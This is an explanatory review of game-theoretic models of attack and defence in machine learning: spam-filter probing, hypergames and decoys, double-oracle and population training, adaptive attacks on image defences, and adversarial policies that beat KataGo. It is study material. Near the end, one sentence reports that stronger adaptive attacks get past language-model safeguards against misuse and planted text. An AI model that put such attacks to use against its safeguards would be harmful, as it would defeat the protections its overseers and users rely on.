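The game account is plausible, but the success of the remedy based on it is weak evidence, because four earlier methods in the same comparison also lost less than half a point between their best and final scores. Wang and colleagues interpret those methods as restoring the balance too, which makes the idea of balance hard to test. The balance is only a level at which two particular training procedures offset each other, not a Nash equilibrium.

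### Separate objectives for the two sides

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the attacker's objective instead. Cross-entropy, the smooth loss usually used in training in place of the error count, is an upper bound on the error. Lowering it therefore helps the defender, but an attacker who raises it may raise the bound without causing any errors.

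An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a successful attack. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and one alteration to an input gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, although the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11, or about 2.2. A second alteration gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7, so the attacker picks the first alteration.

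Robey and colleagues keep the smooth loss for the defender but have the attacker maximise the margin, which is a wrong class's score minus the true class's score. The attacker runs one attack for each wrong class and keeps the best result. If the largest possible margin is positive, the attacker has found an error; otherwise, no error exists within the budget. In practice, the attacker may miss the maximum because it searches in small steps, and it needs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 instead of one.

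Robey and colleagues report that their attack performs as well as AutoAttack on leading CIFAR-10 models, and that training with it gives robustness comparable to standard methods without robust overfitting. They attribute the overfitting to giving the attacker the wrong objective. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated robust overfitting with an attacker that still maximised cross-entropy. The flaw that Robey and colleagues found in the cross-entropy attack is real whatever causes the overfitting.

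### Conditions for settling and cycling

The table covers repeated play. Except where it mentions tests, the predictions rest on proofs.

| Conditions | Prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, many weak features, full retraining on the latest attack only | Weights never converge | Balcan and colleagues |
| Same linear game, but the defender plans for the attack her new weights will provoke | Settles on the robust equilibrium | Balcan and colleagues |
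| Linear classifier, one small update after each attack | Does about as well as planning ahead, in a test on two digits | Balcan and colleagues |
| Zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, both sides following standard learning rules | Circles for ever, though averages approach equilibrium | Mertikopoulos and colleagues |
| Same learning rules, but the only equilibrium is pure | Settles | Mertikopoulos and colleagues |
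| Defender remembers every attack and learns the true labels, a perfectly robust classifier exists, and the Littlestone dimension is finite | Successful attacks stop after a bounded number | Montasser and colleagues |
| Neural network, learning rate cut sharply during adversarial training | Resistance on new images declines, in tests | Wang and colleagues |

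## Deception and mistaken beliefs about the game

In most of the models discussed so far, the attacker can read the classifier or at least knows how it behaves. A real spammer sees only whether his message arrived, so he may be wrong about the filter until he works out how it behaves. The defender may be just as wrong about the spammer's goals and costs.

### Learning a filter by testing it

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) study an attacker who doesn't know how a spam filter works but can send test messages to his own account. He starts with one spam email that the filter blocks and one ordinary email that it delivers. Each change to his ideal sales pitch adds a penalty, and he succeeds if he finds the message with the lowest penalty that the filter delivers. He can do this without an accurate copy of the filter, but the number of tests may grow only polynomially with the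 number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two emails. A weaker version accepts any delivered message whose penalty is within a factor k of the lowest.

Lowd and Meek prove that linear filters are vulnerable to this attack. If features can take any value, the attacker can learn their weights by varying them one at a time until the classification changes. He then changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost, which brings his total cost as close to the minimum as he likes.

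Yes/no features are harder, because finding out whether a given word can affect the verdict is NP-complete. If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, he can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from the delivered email and removes its differences from his spam one at a time, keeping each removal only if the filter still delivers the result. When he can remove no more, he looks for one new change that can replace two old ones. Suppose his spam's score must fall by 3 points and he is left with four added words that each lower it by 0.8. A word that lowers it by 1.6 can replace two of them, and another such word can replace the other two. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would lower the score by more than his two weakest together, so he would find another swap before stopping.

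They tested the method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could use a dictionary of 23,000 words or one of two lists of 1,000. He changed at most 17% more words than necessary in the median run, and 50% more in the worst. Against naive Bayes, the median attack with the 1,000 most common words changed 34 words and took 25,000 queries to the filter. With the whole dictionary, it changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's classification, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter.

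Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, not to save tests, and they say that someone who knows the field could manage with far fewer. The filter also stayed the same throughout. If its owner retrained it every two hours, an attacker would have to send more than three tests a second to finish 25,000 in time. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what an attacker learns about one version of the filter would help against the next.

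### Putting probabilities on the attacker's aims

Game theorists usually model a player who doesn't know another player's payoffs using a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Each player has a type that determines their payoffs, and the other players know only how likely each type is.

In the strict/lenient filter game, suppose that 20% of attackers are reckless and lose 5 when caught, as before, while 80% are cautious and lose 15. The defender can't tell them apart. At equilibrium she is strict 32% of the time, and all the reckless attackers and one in eight of the cautious ones go bold. Overall, 30% of attacks are bold, and she loses 4.4, the same as when she knew the attacker's type. The reckless attackers earn 5.2 instead of the 2 they would get if she knew their type, because the cautious majority leads her to be strict less often.

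Both sides in this game still have to agree that the split is 20 to 80. Adversarial risk analysis drops that requirement and advises only the defender. In the version by Naveiro and colleagues, she puts a probability distribution on everything she doesn't know about the attacker: what a delivered spam earns him, what a change costs, how much risk he likes, and how likely he thinks she is to catch him. She draws a set of values at random, works out his best attack for those values, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which he turns email x into x′ is her probability for that disguise. She then uses

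P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(he turns x into x′) × P(x | spam).

In the 2004 game each of the first probabilities was 0 or 1, because the defender knew exactly what the spammer would do.

The attacker's estimate of the defender's classification is hard to model because it depends on what he thinks she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues have the defender stop at the level where she has no more information and assume a broad distribution there.

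They tried the method on 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, recording only whether each of 54 words appeared. They trained on three-quarters of the mail and tested on the rest, repeating this 100 times, with a simulated spammer who could add one word to each message. The defender's overall accuracy stayed above 90%, while naive Bayes did considerably worse. The defender's filter also beat naive Bayes on unaltered mail, mostly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages.

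In a second, more telling test, the spammer's estimate of his chance of being caught differed from what the defender assumed. When the mismatch was small, the ordinary game-theoretic filter did as well as the one that allowed for uncertainty, and a defender who exaggerated her uncertainty did worse. As the mismatch grew, the ordinary filter fell behind, while the filter that allowed for uncertainty stayed above 87% accuracy in every variant. Still, this spammer was wrong about only one quantity and otherwise chose his attacks as the model assumed. The method also needs much more computation for longer disguises, because the number of possible original messages grows roughly as nᵏ when the spammer adds k words out of n.

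### Hypergames

Brumley (2003) reports in *HYPANT* that P. G. Bennett, who worked on conflict analysis in the 1970s, thought Bayesian players were a poor description of real ones because people in a conflict don't use probabilities to work out what their opponents want. Players also can't assign a probability to a move they have never thought of.

In 1977 Bennett proposed the hypergame, a model in which the players hold different beliefs about what game they are playing. It is a set of games

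H = {G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ},

where Gᵢ contains the players, options and preferences as player i sees them. Any of these may be wrong. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors against someone who doesn't know that scissors exists. He sees that paper never loses to rock, plays paper, and meets a move that wasn't in his game. They compare this with the first military application, a 1979 study by Bennett and Malcolm Dando of the fall of France. In 1940 French planners had largely discounted an armoured attack through the Ardennes, and the main German thrust came that way.

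In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games and don't know it. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that their views differ, as when a filter's owner realises that a spammer overestimates her filter. The game reaches the third level if the spammer has learned the filter's true strength and knows that the owner still thinks he is fooled. He can then hide what he knows until he has a campaign large enough to justify revealing it.

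Russell Vane adapted the idea to military planning around 2000. His planner lists the ways the opponent may be reasoning and gives each a probability, which brings back some of what Bennett objected to. The planner also sets a number g for the fear of being outguessed, and values a plan at

(1 − g) × (expected result) + g × (worst result).

A defender who is sure that the attacker will hide expects to lose 2 with a lenient filter. If he has outguessed her, she loses 10 instead, so her expected loss is 2 + 8g, where g is the probability that he has outguessed her. She can hold her expected loss to 4.4 whatever he does by being strict 80% of the time, so the lenient filter is better only if g is below 0.3.

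Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, conclude that with credible information, hypergame models do no worse than ordinary game theory and may do better. This result depends almost entirely on the information being credible. A defender who estimates g at 0.1 when it is actually 0.5 expects to lose 2.8 but loses 6.

They also found very little work on hypergames in cyber warfare. By 2026, Trencsenyi and colleagues had counted 49 papers that build hypergames into the decisions of software agents or robots, and computer security was the most active field. Many of these concern honeypots, decoy computers meant to attract intruders. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020) models an intruder who mistakes a honeypot for a critical machine. Its algorithm looks for a defence guaranteed to succeed given that mistake, but such a defence doesn't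 always exist.

### A lenient filter that looks strict

Suppose the filter has been strict on 70% of days for a year. The defender now sets it to lenient and leaves it there. Based on the filter's history, the attacker thinks it is strict with probability 0.7. A bold attack is then worth 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 10 = −0.5 to him, so he hides and earns 2. The defender loses 2 a day instead of the 4.4 she would lose in equilibrium. Once the attacker learns the truth, he attacks boldly, and she loses 10 a day until she changes the filter.

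Each day of successful deception lowers her loss by 2.4 compared with the equilibrium, and each day of exposure raises it by 5.6. The false belief therefore has to last at least seven days for every three she takes to react for her to break even.

The attacker's mistaken belief may last a long time, because his toned-down messages get through on either setting and so teach him nothing about the filter. To find out which setting is in use, he has to risk a bold attack, which lowers his expected payoff that day by 2.5. He thinks there is a 30% chance that the filter is lenient, in which case each later day on that setting is worth an extra 8. If the setting lasts one more day, the expected gain from testing is 2.4, slightly too little to justify it. If it lasts two, the expected gain is 4.8, so he should test.

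Those figures assume that the attacker tests with real attacks. A spammer with a test account can instead send himself one bold message at almost no cost and discover the deception within hours.

Bahman Gharesifard and Jorge Cortés, whose work Kovach and colleagues summarise, find something similar for repeated hypergames. Players can get stuck in outcomes that rest on a misperception, and they can take "exploratory" actions to get out. If only one player explores, play ends at an outcome that is rational for that player, but if both explore, play may cycle. Yasuo Sasaki and colleagues call an outcome stable if it would survive the removal of every misperception. A lenient filter facing a hidden attack is not stable in this sense, because an attacker who knew the truth would switch to a bold attack.

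### Decoys as signals

A camera that reports a missile launcher is reacting to a shape, and a plywood copy has the same shape. In game theory, a launcher and a copy that look alike send the same signal. What the observer should make of it follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | real) / P(signal | fake).

If real and fake launchers both always look like launchers, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a picture doesn't change the odds that an object is real. The observer should then rely on how many of the objects in the area are likely to be real.

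The opponent chooses how many decoys to deploy, and his choice depends on what each one costs him. In a made-up example, he has 10 launchers, each worth 10 to both sides, and the player attacking them has 10 missiles that cost her 1 each. She can't count the decoys or tell them from launchers, so she fires at random objects that look right. With N objects in all, he expects to lose 100/N launchers. If a decoy costs k, he does best to add decoys until N = √(1000/k).

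| Cost of a decoy | Decoys he builds | Chance that a "launcher" is real | Launchers lost | Her gain after paying for missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 90 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10% | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, a missile costing 1 has a one in ten chance of winning 10, so she does just as well by not firing. At any lower price she can't do better than that, and the classifier doesn't help her, however accurately it recognises the shape.

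If she adds a heat sensor that flags 90% of launchers and 10% of decoys, with errors unrelated to the camera's, the 90 decoys would no longer protect him as well. Only 9 real objects and 9 fake ones would still be flagged, and the chance that a flagged object is real would rise from 10% to 50%. The opponent will respond by building more decoys, but he now needs ten for each one that passes both sensors, so a convincing fake costs him 1 instead of 0.1. His best choice is about 210 decoys. He then loses 3 launchers instead of 1, and her gain rises from 0 to 20, even though both sides spend more.

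The improvement depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. If a cheap heater inside the plywood fools the second sensor as reliably as the paint fools the camera, her result is again the one in the last row of the table.

Camouflage does the reverse by making the real target look like something harmless. If 10 of every 1,000 trucks on a road are disguised launchers, a signal that looks like a truck has a 1% chance of coming from a launcher. That chance is too low to justify firing even a missile that costs 1, before counting the harm to the drivers of the other 990 trucks.

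Thomas Carroll and Daniel Grosu modelled a similar case, in which a network owner can disguise honeypots as normal computers or normal computers as honeypots, and an intruder can test what he finds. Kovach and colleagues report that Carroll and Grosu showed that disguising every machine of one kind as the other can be an equilibrium, and that the owner does better this way than with truthful signals. João Hespanha and colleagues studied a defender with three units guarding two locations, and concluded that deception can make the attacker's sensors useless. Experiments and the military record are needed to determine how much real decoys cost and how often they draw fire or fool a human intruder.

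### When deception lasts

In Carroll and Grosu's equilibrium, the intruder knows that some machines are honeypots and still can't do better by changing his strategy. The spammer, by contrast, mistakenly thinks a lenient filter is strict, and one test is enough to correct his belief.

Keeping an opponent uncertain can still work after he understands what is happening. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) analyses a case where an attacker moves through a network towards one of two assets while watching how the defender allocates her resources. She randomises so that, when he must choose, he puts the odds between the two possible situations at 53 to 47, the exact odds at which all his moves are equally good for him. The paper reserves the term "purposeful deception" for cases like this, where misleading the opponent improves the defender's equilibrium result, and warns that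 a defender who pursues deception for its own sake may do worse overall.

The filter's owner can do the same by announcing her odds, as she does in the game where she moves first. She loses 3.6 this way, more than the 2 she loses while the attacker believes a lie, but the attacker then has nothing left to discover except the result of each day's random draw.

Some deceptions can last because the deceiver's actions reveal nothing until the deceiver exploits the mistaken belief. In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026), two attackers try to get past a defender who doesn't know how fast they can move. They move at a slower public speed that is the same whatever their true maximum, so the defender can't infer their maximum speeds by watching them. Deception helps only if the attackers couldn't already get the best possible outcome by playing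 openly.

A defender can also lose an advantage slowly, as her opponent gathers data. J. T. House and George Cybenko simulated an attacker who learned how often a defender used each of several modes of play. According to Kovach and colleagues, he needed 3,000 to 5,000 rounds to estimate the frequencies to within five percentage points. The defender could disrupt his learning only to a limited extent. A human intruder would take a long time to play that many rounds, but a program that probes a website once a second would finish in under an hour and a half. The attacker can't exploit the frequencies he learns if they are those of an equilibrium mixture, but if he learns that the filter is always lenient, he can exploit that at once.

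An opponent may also learn from each encounter how to recognise a decoy. In *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), an intruder engages a machine when his belief that it is genuine exceeds his scepticism, and he learns to recognise tricks he has met before. In the table's terms, a decoy he recognises no longer sends the same signal as a genuine machine, so the defender needs a new design.

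Few of these games have a learned classifier as a player. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study one that does. They prove that a defender with limited resources does at least as well at equilibrium when the attacker is misled about the defender's weak points as when the attacker is not.

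## Computing equilibria with double-oracle and population methods

The strict/lenient filter game has four cells, and its equilibrium can be found with a few lines of algebra. A game between an image classifier and its attacker has too many cells to write down. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each one by up to eight brightness levels in either direction. The attacker can therefore choose among as many as 17³⁰⁷² versions of one photograph, while the defender chooses the values of millions of network weights.

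Computers can still find the best response to one given opponent, which is a narrower problem. Attack methods such as PGD approximate the attacker's best response, and training on altered images produces the defender's. The double-oracle method builds an equilibrium from these responses. An oracle here is any procedure that takes the opponent's strategy and returns a best response to it.

### Adding one strategy at a time

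*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double-oracle method for a robot that has to cross a building without being seen by cameras. An opponent places the cameras, and the robot cannot detect them. Each path is a row of the game's table and each camera placement is a column. Two cameras and 100 possible sites give 4,950 columns, and there are far more paths. But once the odds of each placement are fixed, finding the best path is a shortest-path problem that computers solve quickly.

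The algorithm has four steps:

1. Give each side one arbitrary strategy.
2. Solve the small game that contains only the strategies collected so far, for example by linear programming. This gives a mixture for each side.
3. Ask each side's oracle for the best response to the other side's mixture, searching all the strategies in the full game.
4. Add both responses to the small game and return to step 2. Stop if the small game already contained them.

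The best responses also show how far the current solution may be from an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose the payoff is the classifier's accuracy. The defender's mixture guarantees at least the accuracy it achieves against the attacker's best response, so this accuracy is a lower bound on the value of the full game. The accuracy of the defender's best response to the attacker's mixture is an upper bound, because the defender can do no better against that mixture.

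Take two defences and two attacks, with these invented accuracies:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence 1** | 70 | 20 |
| **Defence 2** | 30 | 60 |

Start from defence 1 alone. The best attack on it is B, so the first small game has one cell.

| Small game | Its solution | Defender's best response | Attacker's best response | Value of the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 against B | 20 | Defence 2, scoring 60 | B, leaving 20 | Between 20 and 60 |
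| Defences 1 and 2 against B | Always defence 2, worth 60 | Defence 2, scoring 60 | A, leaving 30 | Between 30 and 60 |
| Defences 1 and 2 against A and B | A mixture worth 45 | Nothing better | Nothing better | 45 |

In the last round, the defender uses defence 1 with the probability p that makes both attacks equally good:

70p + 30(1 − p) = 20p + 60(1 − p), so p = 3/8.

The defender uses defence 2 the other 5/8 of the time, and the attacker uses each attack half the time. Defence 2 is the best single defence, but it guarantees the defender only 30.

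If each side replied only to the other's latest choice, they would cycle endlessly from defence 1 to attack B, defence 2, attack A and back to defence 1. The double oracle avoids this cycle because it keeps every earlier strategy in the small game.

In this example the method adds every strategy, so it saves no work. If the defender also had a third defence that scored 40 against both attacks, its worst-case score would be higher than that of either other defence, and anyone looking for one robust model would choose it. The double oracle would never add it, because defence 2 does better against B and both original defences score 45 against the attacker's final mixture. In large games the savings come from strategies like this one that never enter the table.

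McMahan and colleagues prove that the method reaches an equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game. Because the strategies are finite, the oracles eventually find no new ones, and the two bounds are then equal. In the worst case, the method adds every row and column and takes longer than solving the full game directly. For games with many successive moves, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

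On the robot problem, the double oracle did much better than its worst case. With a floor plan of 135 by 113 squares and 92 possible camera placements, it needed 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds, while a standard solver took 8,713 seconds on the full problem. McMahan and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the solver running short of memory, but even on the coarsest plan the double oracle took 1.9 seconds and the solver 56.8. In one example with 32 possible placements, the opponent's mixed strategy put 99% of its probability on four of them.

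### Training against a population

A security team's strategy is usually a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation. Nobody can search all possible policies for an exact best response, so Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles, a method that trains a neural network to find a good response.

Each side keeps a population of trained policies. The computer plays every defender against every attacker and records the average results in a table. It uses the table to work out a weight for each policy. It then trains a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other population according to those weights. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. The new policies join the populations, and the process repeats.

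Population methods train each new attacker or defender network against a weighted mix of the other side's earlier strategies. Equilibrium weights give the double-oracle method, with trained networks as the oracles. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives alternating training, which can cycle. Equal weights give fictitious play, an older method in which each side responds to the average of the other's past strategies.

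The opponents do not change while a new policy trains, so the learner's environment is fixed and standard single-player methods apply. If both sides learned at once, each side's environment would change as the other learned.

### Alerts, servers and snares

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, applied the approach to security teams that receive more alerts than they can investigate. A fixed priority order is dangerous because an attacker can choose attacks whose alerts nobody reads. In each half-hour period of the game, the attacker chooses attacks within an effort budget, and the team then chooses which alerts to investigate within its own budget. The attacker sees all outstanding alerts and knows the probabilities the team uses to randomize its choice, but not the outcome for that period. An attack fails if the team investigates any alert the attack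 triggered.

The first test used recorded network traffic and Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. To imitate a larger network, Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alerts by 100, to about 92,000 per period. In one set of runs, the defender could investigate 1,000 of them. Some attacks trigger far more alerts than others. A brute-force attack triggers 1,230 alerts of a type with about 7,200 false ones, so ten random checks of that type catch it 79% of the time. A web attack triggers six alerts among 1,600 false ones, so ten checks catch it only 4% of the time. A policy that learns such differences can assign checks to the alert types where they are useful.

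The learned policy was 50% better for the defender than dividing the budget evenly among alert types, and the even division was much better than Suricata's own priorities. In a second test, on credit-card fraud, the learned policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse there than an even division, because they plan for one period at a time while the attacker adapts over many. Tong and colleagues note that the process might never stop, because the set of possible policies is infinite, but in their experiments it stopped within 15 rounds.

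Their game is zero-sum, a restriction that Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) dropped in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*. Moving-target defence means continually changing a system's configuration so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. In the 2019 game, the two sides compete for ten servers over 1,000 time steps. Each probe of a server raises the next one's chance of success, from about 5% on the first probe to 39% on the tenth. The defender can reimage a server, which erases the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven steps.

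Such a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the starting strategies can affect which one the method finds. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore started some runs from hand-written strategies and others from players that did nothing. Across six runs with the same settings, the defender's payoff was between about 87 and 90, and the attacker's between 46 and 51. Training one policy took about an hour and a half, and the payoffs settled after roughly four trainings for each side.

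The learned defence did worse than one hand-written rule against some attackers. The rule reimages a server after more than seven probes, or after a period without any. It scored 0.7 to 5.2 points higher than the learned mixture against the four hand-written attackers, one of which does nothing, and about one point lower against the learned attacker. An equilibrium mixture protects against the strongest attacker that training has produced, but it may do worse than a simple rule against weaker ones.

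Poachers are unlikely to play an equilibrium, so *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) models their behaviour from past records. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to predict how many snares poachers set in each square kilometre, given last month's patrols, the terrain and the distance to the park boundary. The forecasts had a mean squared error of 23.46, only about 4% lower than the 24.40 for linear regression.

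Because the forecast may be wrong, the rangers play against an imaginary opponent who can change it. He picks the distribution of snares that harms the park most, among those within a KL divergence of ρ from the forecast. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Each round of the double oracle adds one distribution to the opponent's strategies and one patrol plan to the rangers'. The method provably gets close to an equilibrium, with high probability, after finitely many rounds and samples.

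### Mixtures of image classifiers

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) apply only the second step of the double oracle to image classifiers in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*. They fix a list of defences and a list of attacks, test every attack against every defence, and solve the resulting game by linear programming, without using an oracle to add new attacks or defences.

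The CIFAR-10 experiment used seven defences, including adversarially trained networks and networks that randomly transform each picture before classifying it. There were 28 attacks, one aimed at each defence and one at each pair. Each attack produced 1,000 altered pictures, 800 to fill in the table and 200 for testing. On average, attacks on one defence fooled another only about 22% of the time, so mixing defences could help.

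These percentages are the lowest accuracies under any attack on the list. The experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, used four defences and ten attacks.

| Defender's strategy | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 45 | 11 |
| One defence at a time, equal odds | 51.6 | 18.3 |
| One defence at a time, equilibrium odds | 56.4 | 22.4 |
| Groups of defences that vote, equilibrium odds | 62.9 | 24.5 |
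| Voting groups that may also reject a picture | 82.3 | 57.4 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing among the defences with equal probability improves on the best single defence by about seven points, and using the equilibrium probabilities adds about five more. The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because there rejecting an altered picture counts as stopping the attack. Defenders who can reject pictures also reject some unaltered ones. The groups that could reject got about 83% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with about 94% for the voting groups.

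Solving the game takes little computing time. Running the defences on all 22,400 altered pictures took most of the 2.9 hours of computing. Scoring the groups and solving the largest table took about five minutes.

Meunier and colleagues also start from a fixed set of classifiers, but their oracle searches for attacks on the mixture as a whole. At each step, it alters every input to raise the mixture's average loss as much as possible. The algorithm then measures how each classifier does on the altered inputs and moves probability away from those that do badly. After T steps, the best mixture found so far has an adversarial risk within

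2δ + 2M√L / √T

of the lowest possible. L is the number of classifiers, M is the largest possible loss, and δ is the oracle's error, the most by which its attack's effect on any classifier differs from that of a truly best attack. With four classifiers and M = 1, the second term falls to 0.04 after 10,000 steps. The first term never shrinks. If δ is 0.05, the mixture may remain 0.10 worse than the best one however long the algorithm runs.

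Finding the best attack is usually NP-hard, so their second algorithm avoids the search. It draws random alterations of each input and replaces the worst loss by a smooth average that gives most weight to the highest losses:

α × ln( average of exp(loss/α) ).

The problem then becomes smooth and convex, and standard methods solve it quickly. A smaller α brings the average closer to the true worst case but raises the bound on the sampling error, which contains the factor exp(M/α). That factor is about 22,000 when M is 1 and α is 0.1. Random sampling worked in a test with two features and ten linear classifiers, where 1,000 draws per input probably came close to the worst alteration. A photograph has thousands of values, and random changes rarely resemble a good attack. For networks, Meunier and colleagues therefore switched to a heuristic that alternates between training the classifiers on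 attacks against the current mixture and updating the odds. This heuristic produced their small gain on CIFAR-10.

### When the oracle misses an attack

The 2003 convergence guarantee requires exact best responses. In the second round of the worked example, the defender always uses defence 2, and the attacker's oracle should return attack A. If it misses A and returns B again, the method stops because the small game already contains both players' responses. It then reports a value of 60, although defence 2 guarantees only 30.

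A weak oracle for the attacker always makes the defender look safer than she is. A weak oracle for the defender makes the game look worse for her than it is, because it misses defences that would help. Eghtesad and colleagues acknowledge that approximate responses void the convergence guarantee, and rely instead on their payoffs having settled. But payoffs settle whenever training stops finding improvements, either because none exist or because the training is too weak to find them.

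Rathbun and colleagues' experiments show how large the error can be. They built a detector from two networks that rejects a picture when the two disagree. On Tiny ImageNet, their first attack on pairs of networks left it with 85.3% accuracy. They then adapted the attack to push both networks towards the same wrong answer, and accuracy fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, the same change cut accuracy from 60.4% to 10.4%. They included the adapted attack in their game, but another equally strong attack could still be missing. Their game has no attack aimed at more than two defences at once, partly because their method works poorly against three. A missing attack also made Pinot and colleagues' random pairs look strong.

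Larger populations make such gaps less likely but require more computation. With ten policies on each side, the table has 100 pairings, and adding one more policy to each side adds 21. Every new policy also needs its own training run. If the defender deploys a voting ensemble, every member must also run on every image.

### Attacks outside the game

In a zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium mixture guarantees the defender at least the game's value against any attacker limited to the listed attacks, however he chooses among them. Tong and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the attacker after training. When the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, the defender's result was about 5% worse in the intrusion test and less than 10% worse in the fraud test. They also tried attackers who spread their effort evenly and attackers who went for the most damaging attacks first. In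 the fraud test, one of the earlier game-theoretic methods beat the learned policy by 8% to 13% against attackers who put the most damaging attacks first, but it did nearly 18% worse when the defender had a large budget and the attacker planned carefully.

All these attackers chose from the same seven kinds of attack. The intrusion data contained eight, but Tong and colleagues removed the one that triggered no alerts, since investigating alerts can never catch it. An attacker who could invent new attacks would look for ones that trigger no alerts.

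In the two-defence example, suppose someone invents attack C, against which defence 1 scores 10 and defence 2 scores 5. The 3/8 to 5/8 mixture, worth 45 in the first calculation, scores about 7 against C, and nothing in that calculation indicated this weakness. When the defender adds C to the table and solves the game again, her best strategy is to always use defence 1, and the value falls to 10.

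The first calculation did give her an upper limit of 45 on what she can guarantee with those two defences, because adding attacks to the list can never raise the figure. A low computed value is therefore firm evidence that a set of defences is weak, but a high value may fall when someone finds a better attack.

The green-security model allows for some departures from its forecast, but mostly mild ones. Raising the probability of a poaching tactic from one in a thousand to one in ten requires a KL divergence of about 0.37. Starting from one in a million requires about 1.06, so the rangers would need nearly three times the tolerance ρ to prepare for that increase. If the forecast gives a tactic zero probability, the model excludes it at every value of ρ.

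Once the defender has examples of a new attack, she can quickly measure her existing defences against it and find new odds. Training a defence that resists the attack takes longer, about an hour and a half per policy in the server game. She can do neither until somebody notices the attack.

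## Experiments with several rounds of attack and repair

In the research literature, one team usually publishes a defence with its own test results, and another team then studies that defence and designs an attack against it. The defender commits first and the attacker follows, as in a Stackelberg game. Most papers stop there, without letting the defender repair the defence.

### Defences that other people tested again

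Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven hid the gradient, the direction of change that raises the classifier's loss fastest and that attacks such as PGD follow. By estimating that direction in other ways, Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training, which does not hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Researchers then began to test new defences against attacks designed for them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen recent defences they picked, almost all of which had been tested this way. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken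 an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack on random pairs of networks exposed a similar mistake.

Image classifiers have become more robust since 2018, but slowly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it for the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. Ten models from that list, which *Auto-ART* (2026) used for its own tests, score from 43.21% to 70.69%. The ten do not include the leader, which is a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). AutoAttack is a fixed package of four attack methods, so its score is an upper limit on a model's accuracy against an attacker who has studied that model. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic attack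 can replace that study. Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past the safeguards meant to stop users or planted text from making a model misbehave.

### A Go program and the programs trained to beat it

The longest published run of attack and repair comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, capture enemy groups by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, using a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning. Each position it explores is called a "visit". With only 64 visits per move, recent versions play better than any human.

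Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat one frozen version of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. The researchers measured computation in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work by one graphics processor of a standard type.

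After 20 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of what KataGo's own training had taken, the attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and at that point the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass when passing might change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

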